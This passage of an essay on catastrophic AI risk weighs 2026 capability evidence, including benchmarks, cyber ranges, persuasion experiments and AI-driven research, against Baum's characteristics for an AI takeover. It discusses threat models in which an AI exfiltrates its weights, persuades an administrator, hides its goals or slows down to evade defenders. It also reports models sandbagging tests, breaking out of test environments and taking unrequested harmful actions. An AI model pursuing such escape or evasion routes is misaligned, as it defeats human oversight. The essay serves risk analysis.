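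The two scores led to an argument about whether the model or the software around it, usually called a harness, had passed the test. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) stresses the 37-point gap between the scores. The standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's harness also keeps the model's earlier hidden reasoning, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. About five weeks before the Astra results, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of those settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

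The two settings stop a model from losing its earlier reasoning, but give it no information about the games. The higher score therefore seems the better guide to how well the model reasons, and the lower one shows how much it depends on outside software for its memory. By December, Faisal (2026) had reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, again with the special setup.

Small systems have improved too. Entrants in the ARC Prize contest must run their programs offline on limited hardware. Faisal also reports that the best score on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%. These results make TechTalks' claim that LLMs have only crystallised intelligence very hard to maintain. However, the games are small, have fixed rules, take place on a grid, and include nobody who is trying to deceive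 the player.

### Learning after training

A person who plays a new game for a month becomes good at it, but an LLM's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it starts every conversation with the same knowledge and skills. Anything it learns while working has to stay in its context (the text it can currently read) or in files it can reread.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on an open Chinese LLM. The agent tested guesses about the games' rules in short bursts of actions. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, and read them when its context filled up. It scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 ranking without having its weights trained on the test games.

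*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many colleagues, including Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, measures how far AI still falls short of AGI. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory of human intelligence to divide general intelligence into ten abilities worth 10 points each.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
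|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The individual scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers disguise this weakness by giving models a very long context. GPT-5 is well over a year old, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that a current model would score higher for reasoning.

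The scale is a poor measure of danger. It weights the ten abilities equally, although speech would matter much less than reasoning to a system breaking into computers. Each score is also capped at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so AI's later proofs could not raise its total score.

Notes are a limited substitute for learning. They work well for facts and procedures, but much of what an experienced negotiator or laboratory technician knows is hard to write down. Notes also take up room in the context, and an agent that has worked for a year would have to find the right one at the right time. But a thousand copies of an agent can share one set of files, which people can't do with their experience, and developers can train a new version on what the old one did. The lack of continual learning would hamper a long campaign much more than a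 single attack.

### Longer tasks and matters of judgement

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt every task about eight times. It then fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. Written out, the curve is:

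P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, k is how steeply the curve falls, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and k is 1, the model would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon refers to how long a person would take, though people often misread it as how long a model can work unattended.

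GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, according to a review of the work on emptysqua.re. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and o3 reached nearly two hours. METR estimated a horizon of more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recently about every four.

The figures for long tasks are uncertain. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. The upper limit of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the tasks and found that those taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30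 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress of earlier years came from that easier increase.

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord found that METR's data fitted a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. This model has the same form as LeCun's formula. Under it, an agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes. A takeover plan that could not survive a single serious mistake would need that kind of reliability over months.

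METR has since had trouble finding tasks that are difficult enough. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. The model completed some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered. By November, METR (2026) was calling the next version, Mythos 5.2, a substantial step up from Fable 5.1, and specified that this applied to "verifiable tasks", where success can be checked.

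*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a wider update published that month, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

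Results are similar for ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the jobs of staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this pattern. A program can check and reward millions of attempts at coding or mathematics problems, but nobody can quickly tell whether a research plan was wise. Planning a takeover seems mostly as hard to judge as a research plan, although a program could check some parts of it, such as breaking into a particular network.

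### The proofs of late 2026

The claim that LLMs can't reason beyond their data has failed most clearly in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula overestimates their number by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error there can't exceed about 1.1 million, and it sets a similar limit for every larger number.

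The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Mathematical proofs show that two of those programs cannot accept a false argument.

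The length of the proof counts against LeCun's argument. His formula would give it about a one in 24 million chance of being correct if a single bad line could ruin it and only one line in a million had an uncaught error. A proof this long was possible because a checker could reject faulty steps as they were written.

Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that AI might help to prove it by 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year.

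Claude and Alpöge produced the proof together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a description of months of repeated work under expert guidance. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to settle the hypothesis, and Claude failed but found a new partial result. The proof is evidence of what an LLM and an excellent mathematician can do together.

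The invariant subspace problem is a cleaner test of the model. An operator is a rule that transforms every point in a space, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. Every complex matrix of more than one dimension has an invariant subspace besides the trivial ones (the zero point and the whole space). Mathematicians spent decades asking whether the same is true in Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but infinitely many dimensions. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample, an operator with no such subspace.

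An internal Claude model found the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The paper is five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research", 2026). Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) separately rebuilt the formal version, which three checking programs accepted. The audit also confirmed that the proof is about Hilbert space, not the broader class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians already had counterexamples that a model might have copied.

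Neither proof was in any text Claude had read. The Riemann proof does draw on much of the number theory of the past 50 years, and a sceptic can reply that Claude only recombined known ideas. Human mathematicians do this too, and if it can settle questions that defeated them for generations, being able only to recombine ideas is not much of a limit.

### What mathematics leaves out

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* imagines an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computers to do so. Williams reports that when the proof came, Yudkowsky called the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks Yudkowsky may be right, but that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so an AI that settles the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a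 wedding.

A failed attempt to seize power can have much worse consequences for an AI system than a failed attempt to prove a theorem. If each attempt at a proof has a one in 1,000 chance of success and failures use up only computing time, the system can make 5,000 attempts and have a more than 99% chance that at least one works. If each attempt to seize power has the same chance of success, but each failure has a 50% chance of getting the system caught and shut down for good, its chance of ever succeeding is at most about 0.2%, however many attempts it plans to make.

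Smith made a similar argument in 2023. He said that an LLM that talked people into disasters would have to begin with the destruction of humanity, because any smaller crime would put everyone on guard. That is too strong, since organisations don't always notice or learn from small failures, and a system could rehearse in simulations or on targets that nobody watches. But simulations of people would be only as accurate as the system's model of people, which could pass every test and still fail in new conditions, as the model in the taxi experiment did when the streets changed.

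Proving a theorem also doesn't involve an opponent. There is some evidence that language models can compete against opponents who adapt. In 2022 Meta's Cicero ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game that depends on making and breaking alliances. However, Cicero used a separate program to choose its strategy, and Diplomacy has only seven players and a fixed set of rules. None of the tests in which AI now excels resembles a campaign against governments, which would last for months or years, with no list of permitted moves and few clear signs of who was winning.

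AI is further behind at physical work. It can design a factory on a computer, but people still have to build it. RAND's team counted the ability to keep operating without people among the four things an AI would need to cause extinction. Mathematical skill contributes to that ability only indirectly, perhaps by speeding up the design of better robots.

These gaps offer less protection against people who use AI as a weapon. A human attacker can supply the long-term strategy, do some of the physical work, and leave the AI the technical problems, which are often the kind it can already solve and check.

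## Tests of the other abilities a takeover would need

An AI that planned a takeover well would still have to break into secured computers, win people's help, and buy or steal the resources it needed. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) compared the abilities a takeover might require with what LLMs could then do. He concluded that LLMs fell well short and recommended monitoring each ability for changes. Two years later, some of these abilities have changed much more than others.

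### Baum's seven characteristics

Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, based the first six characteristics on a list in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The seventh is about what a system would do with the other six.

- **C1, intelligence amplification:** increasing its own abilities, for example by getting more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code.
- **C2, strategizing:** planning to reach distant goals despite intelligent opposition.
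- **C3, social manipulation:** getting people or institutions to help, knowingly or not, through persuasion, trade, deception, distraction or coercion.
- **C4, hacking:** finding and exploiting security flaws in computer systems.
- **C5, technology research:** leading the development of new technologies, such as weapons or surveillance.
- **C6, economic productivity:** earning money, or automating the economy until it no longer needs people.
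- **C7, dangerous goals:** pursuing something that would lead it to take over the world and then use its control in a catastrophic way.

He combined them in a simple formula:

R = PT(C1...C6) × PK(C7)

R is the risk that a particular AI system, or group of systems, causes a takeover catastrophe. PT is the probability that it could take over, which depends on the first six characteristics. PK is the probability that it would cause a takeover catastrophe if it could, which depends on its goals. If PT were 2% and PK were 25%, R would be 0.5%. Baum's definition of catastrophe includes a large fall in the human population or in living conditions, so the probability of extinction could be much lower than R.

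Baum didn't specify in the formula how the six abilities combine to give PT, because one ability can assist another. For example, tricking an employee may yield a password, and profits can pay for research. He also warned that the abilities might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover.

In 2024 Baum judged PT to be low, perhaps very low. He saw substantial promise in LLMs only for social manipulation and economic productivity, and had doubts about both. They were worst at strategizing, which he considered arguably the most important ability. In one test he cites, GPT-4 was told to write a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order. It wrote "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we".

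He didn't put PT at zero, because LLMs might have abilities that nobody had noticed or that they were hiding, and because nobody knows exactly what a takeover requires. He was much less certain about future LLMs. He thought deep learning probably had fundamental limits, and he cited a projection that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. Reinforcement learning has since given developers another way to improve models. The best models now plan well when a program can check the result, but they are less reliable when a plan depends on judgement.

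### Breaking into networks

Baum accepted in 2024 that LLMs were useful to hackers, but people were using them as tools. A takeover would require a system to carry out attacks by itself, for its own purposes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests part of this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for a model to attack.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

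AISI then tested three OpenAI models on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

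| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

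The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse such work, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in 20.

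A simulated network may also be easier to attack than real products. The security company Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find flaws in real software and hardware that were unknown to the makers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
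| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI. But the newer model did much better at every level except the highest, where neither model solved anything.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability "Critical", its most serious rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. AISI said its results supported the rating. The results fit the second criterion better, because Zero Energy was one simulated company rather than many real critical systems.

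Baum's distinction between a tool and an autonomous attacker therefore largely no longer applies to networks of this kind, although the models still attacked because people had told them to. Hacking could also help with other items on his list. A system that could break into data centres could steal computing power or copy itself to places its developers didn't control. However, breaking into a company gives an attacker only what that company's computers control, which is usually far less than a government or an army controls.

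### Persuading people

Social manipulation was one of the two abilities in which Baum already saw promise. In one of his examples, GPT-4 persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines, by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight. Researchers have since run much larger experiments.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers paid the human experts well and gave them time to prepare. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics.

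| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved a little, but not by a statistically significant amount.

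AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

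The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were very bad at noticing when they were told something false.

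When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

These participants had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour discussing politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for their own purposes. After four weeks of normal use, some participants' chatbots began arguing against the participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the eight weeks.

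The hidden campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the result by about 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

The chatbot's main problem was finding opportunities to mention basic income. After five weeks it had done so with only a third of the people it was trying to persuade. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40% of the group never saw a mention. If the campaign had no effect on those people, its average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

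Both results seem right. Chatbots are very good at arguing with people who are willing to argue, but they don't easily change the minds of people who came to them for something else. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with willing participants probably overstate the danger to democracies.

But a takeover might not depend on public opinion. An AI trying to escape its developers might need only one administrator to approve an access request, and it wouldn't matter if the administrator regretted it a month later. The experiments are weaker evidence about this kind of persuasion, because nobody in them was asked to break an employer's rules, keep a secret or take a risk. Giving 20 pence to a children's charity is a very different request. Baum's category also includes payment and coercion, which neither study tested. Someone who would never be persuaded to help a rogue AI might still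 do a small job for it if the pay was good and the client seemed ordinary.

### Speeding up AI research

Baum found some early examples of LLMs improving LLMs. In one experiment, models wrote a million programming problems with solutions and were then trained on this material to improve their programming. But he thought there would be much more reason to worry if existing LLMs were doing most of the leading research on new ones. In 2024, progress came from human researchers and huge spending on computing power.

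The best figures on how far this has changed come from Google DeepMind. By September 2026, AI was making 91.3% of its code changes, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) ("AI has started to 'improve itself'. Are we really finished?"). But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a finished change to the shared code) were "fully autonomous", a category that allowed up to two rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people had to choose the direction, correct the AI several times or rewrite important parts.

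In October, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal measure of model ability had been rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

It may seem strange that AI could write nine-tenths of the code without making progress much faster. Huxiu explains this partly with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a longer process:

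Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to develop a new model, and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.37 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the project would be only 1.43 times faster. Training a large model takes months, and building new data centres and chips can take years. AI can speed up some of that work too, but it can't eliminate all the time it takes.

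On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a rather different account, telling the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a significant factor in the company's recent progress (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). AI now helps its researchers design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find errors. He credited this approach with better models and a faster release schedule, which produced four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He didn't claim the process could run by itself, and he said people would continue to oversee it.

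The two accounts could both be true. Releasing four versions of one model in five weeks is fast, but it doesn't show that the underlying technology is improving four times as fast. AI might also be the reason progress has stayed steady. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company could need more and more help from AI to keep to its old trend. The October finding deserves more weight for now because it rests on measurements, while the November account rests on an interview given just after a run of successful product launches. But four of the models Kavukcuoglu based his remarks on came out between mid-October and mid-November, so the September figures can't cover everything that went into them.

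These figures come from a company that supplies its AI with chips, data and thousands of expert colleagues. An AI trying to improve itself against people's wishes would have to steal most of those things and hide the work. Copying itself would be much easier, because it would need only enough hacking ability to get its weights out of the company's computers and enough computing power to run them. A thousand copies could do more work than one, even if none of them were more intelligent than the original.

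### Technology research and economic output

In 2024, scientific LLMs were tools for human scientists, and often poor ones. Baum cites Galactica, a Meta model meant to help with science, which went offline after three days because it kept inventing findings. A takeover might require AI to choose a technology, work out how to build it, and run the project itself.

The best evidence that AI can do research without human direction still comes from fields where it can check its own work. An internal Claude model found the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, and the models that beat Zero Energy invented some of their methods during the attack. Results are much worse where success is a matter of judgement, as when METR asked models to design tests of AI.

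Physical technologies add a further difficulty. A new weapon or robot has to work in the world, and finding out whether it does can take months of building and testing. Any people an AI hired to do this might lack the skill or start asking questions. (Biological weapons are the case that worries people most, mainly because a human attacker could do the laboratory work.)

Economic productivity can mean earning enough to buy computing power or pay people. It can also mean running an economy that no longer needs humans, which would be far harder.

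AI models may already be able to earn some money, although a well-known early attempt went badly. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude managed a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It found suppliers and dealt with customers, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, so the shop lost money. That model is now very old, and a current one would probably do better. A hostile AI also might not need much money. At the median cost in AISI's test, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attacks like the one on Zero Energy.

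Doing people's jobs without supervision is harder. Google DeepMind's 11.9% is one of the few measurements of this in a real workplace, and it comes from programming, the field in which AI is strongest. Hong also tested models on the real work of Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard for an employee. Both measurements cover only work at a computer, but AI would also need to do physical work to manage without people altogether. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, argues that when AI could become self-sufficient depends on humanoid robots. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has no obvious reason to play down what AI can do.

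### The list in late 2026

Baum suggested using the characteristics he identified as warning signs. He thought that if they changed significantly, governments might be justified in taking stronger measures, including halting development until someone had dealt with the danger.

| Characteristic | Baum's judgement in 2024 | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Limited to narrow fields, and far from what a takeover needs | AI writes most code at Google DeepMind, but people still direct most changes, and the company measured no significant speed-up |
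| Strategizing | Poor even on basic tasks | Strong on problems with checkable answers, weaker on open-ended ones |
| Social manipulation | Substantial promise, with some serious flaws | More persuasive than expert humans in open conversation, but much less effective when persuading covertly |
| Hacking | Useful as a tool, but not an autonomous attacker | Broke into a well-secured simulated network without help or opposition |
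| Technology research | A tool for human scientists | Original results in mathematics and computer security, little evidence of leading physical research |
| Economic productivity | Substantial promise, but poorly suited to automating everything | Does a growing share of programming, but not whole jobs to an employer's standard |
| Dangerous goals | Unclear, because LLMs might not understand the world well enough to have any | Still disputed, though some models have taken harmful actions nobody asked for |

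Hacking has improved the most, followed by strategizing. Baum wrote that a takeover was hardest to imagine without strategizing, so we can't simply apply his verdict of "low, perhaps very low" to current models. PT must be higher than it was in 2024, but the evidence doesn't show how much higher.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded, much as Baum did, that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. But it came out in February, two months before any model completed even AISI's small network. It predates the June persuasion study, GPT-6 Astra's September results on unfamiliar games, the mathematical proofs of November and December, and Zero Energy. It also predates OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements that summer that models had broken out of their test environments.

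The experts' conclusion may still be correct, since none of the later tests required a model to pursue a plan for months against opposition. But it is now weak evidence about the best models, because the experts were judging models that would have failed several of the tests above.

### Combining the abilities against resistance

How much the improvements matter depends on whether a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of being good enough at hacking for a takeover and an independent 10% chance of being economically productive enough. If a takeover needs both abilities, the chance that the AI has what it needs is 8%. If either is enough, because stolen money would be as useful as earned money, the chance is 82%. Baum's formula is compatible with both assumptions.

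It is easy to imagine how an AI could make up for some missing abilities. If it couldn't design a robot, it could steal the plans for one, and if it was bad at strategy, it could get advice from a person who didn't know whom they were advising. Baum also thought that the greater danger might come from systems that combined an LLM with other software to supply what it lacked. It is harder to see how an AI could run mines and power stations without robots or obedient workers.

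Separate tests can also exaggerate a system's power by letting it use each ability openly, whereas an AI planning a takeover would often need to hide either its goals or the fact that it was an AI. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI outdid the coached debaters by writing faster than any human could. A system pretending to be human would have to write more slowly, and would apparently lose its advantage. In the basic income experiment, persuasion was about a tenth as effective when the chatbot had to be subtle.

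The cyber ranges were also easier to attack than a defended network would be. AISI has acknowledged that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy had no defenders either. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour and could then shut it out, GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 45% chance of remaining unnoticed for its median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours, would have about an 11% chance. Both models succeeded every time in the real test, but under this assumption the faster one would be about four times as likely to succeed. A model that knew it was being watched might work more slowly to avoid attention, or choose a different method.

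People who noticed one attack would prepare for the next. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy results. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses before an attacker does, though a flaw in a hospital or power station may take months to fix.

Testing abilities one at a time can also make a system look weaker than it is. A model that failed to break into a network by technical means might succeed by asking an employee for a password, but AISI's range had no employees, so it could not test this. Thousands of copies could try many targets at once, and a single success might provide the money or computing power for the next stage. Models may also do worse on purpose if they suspect they are being tested.

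This applies mainly to a rapid takeover by a single system, which would have to overcome people trying to stop it. Baum's other scenario is a gradual takeover, much like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. The AI systems wouldn't have to hack or deceive anyone, and people might not resist much until late in the process. But the systems would have to do nearly everyone's work well enough for employers to stop needing people, and in late 2026 AI systems still could not replace the staff of one small research organisation.

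## The case for weaponisation as the likeliest route

An AI that can't do a whole office job might still solve the technical problems that stop someone from building a weapon. Some people therefore think weaponisation is the most likely way for AI to cause a catastrophe.

### Why weaponisation could come first

Some people already want to kill strangers in large numbers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) begins its discussion of malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. Weaponisation does not depend on faulty training giving a model a harmful goal, because the people using the model would already have one.

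An AI could help such a group without having its own goals, deceiving its developers, resisting shutdown or being able to survive without people. It also wouldn't have to be AGI, since a model that was excellent at biology but poor at most other tasks would be just as useful. Weaponisation could therefore become possible years before a takeover does.

Franzen put a version of this view to a wide audience in September 2026. He has liked generative AI since he first tried ChatGPT, and he agrees with President Trump that people shouldn't overreact to fears of extinction. But he thinks the real danger is people using AI against one another, and that Trump's own administration has provided the clearest evidence of it.

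Franzen fears AI itself less because he thinks a very powerful one would value humanity and friendly AIs could fight a hostile one. If he is right, people would also have some protection from human attackers, since an AI that valued humanity would presumably refuse to help exterminate it, and friendly AIs could help design vaccines. His ranking makes most sense if attackers use weaker systems, or ones whose refusals they have removed. That fits the idea that weaponisation comes first. But the danger that comes first isn't always likelier in the long run, because although it has more years to happen, people also have more years to foresee it and build defences.

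### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks and his co-authors, all from the Center for AI Safety, sort catastrophic risks from AI by what causes them.

| Source | Kind of cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to help make a pathogen |
| AI race | Structural | Armies automate their weapons because their rivals are doing so |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | A careless company lets thieves steal a dangerous model |
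| Rogue AIs | Internal to the AI | A system seeks power against its developers' wishes |

Weaponisation covers the violent part of malicious use and the military part of the AI race. Malicious use also includes propaganda and mass surveillance, which could help a dictator keep power forever but would not kill everyone. The four sources of risk can worsen one another, as when a company's poor security lets terrorists get hold of a model. Hendrycks and colleagues call the growing power of malicious actors one of the most severe threats of the coming decades, but they don't rank it above the other three sources, so the claim that weaponisation is the most likely route goes further than they do.

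Their argument about bioterrorism depends mainly on numbers. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that figure many times over. If N people are able to attempt an attack, and each has a probability q of doing so in a given year, then:

P(at least one attempt) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose q, the chance that a capable person makes an attempt in a given year, is one in a million. The chance of at least one attempt that year is then about 3% with 30,000 capable people and about 95% with 3 million. As more people become capable, even a small fraction with bad intentions could matter a great deal, because one reckless or malicious person could undo everyone else's caution.

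The formula treats everyone as equally likely to attack, which is probably wrong. Most of the existing 30,000 spent years training beside colleagues who might have noticed something wrong. Newcomers trained by a chatbot would have had no such scrutiny, so their q could be higher. However, nearly all of their attempts might fail because they had depended on a chatbot for their training. The strength of the argument depends on its assumption that AI can turn large numbers of untrained people into capable ones, which researchers can test.

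AI can also help with chemical weapons. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it generated 40,000 candidates within six hours. The system was not an LLM, and an attacker would still have to produce the chemicals in quantity. Chemicals also don't reproduce, so the death toll depends on how much an attacker can make and spread. Disease matters far more to the question of extinction because it can spread to people the attacker never came near.

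### Lone attackers, groups and states

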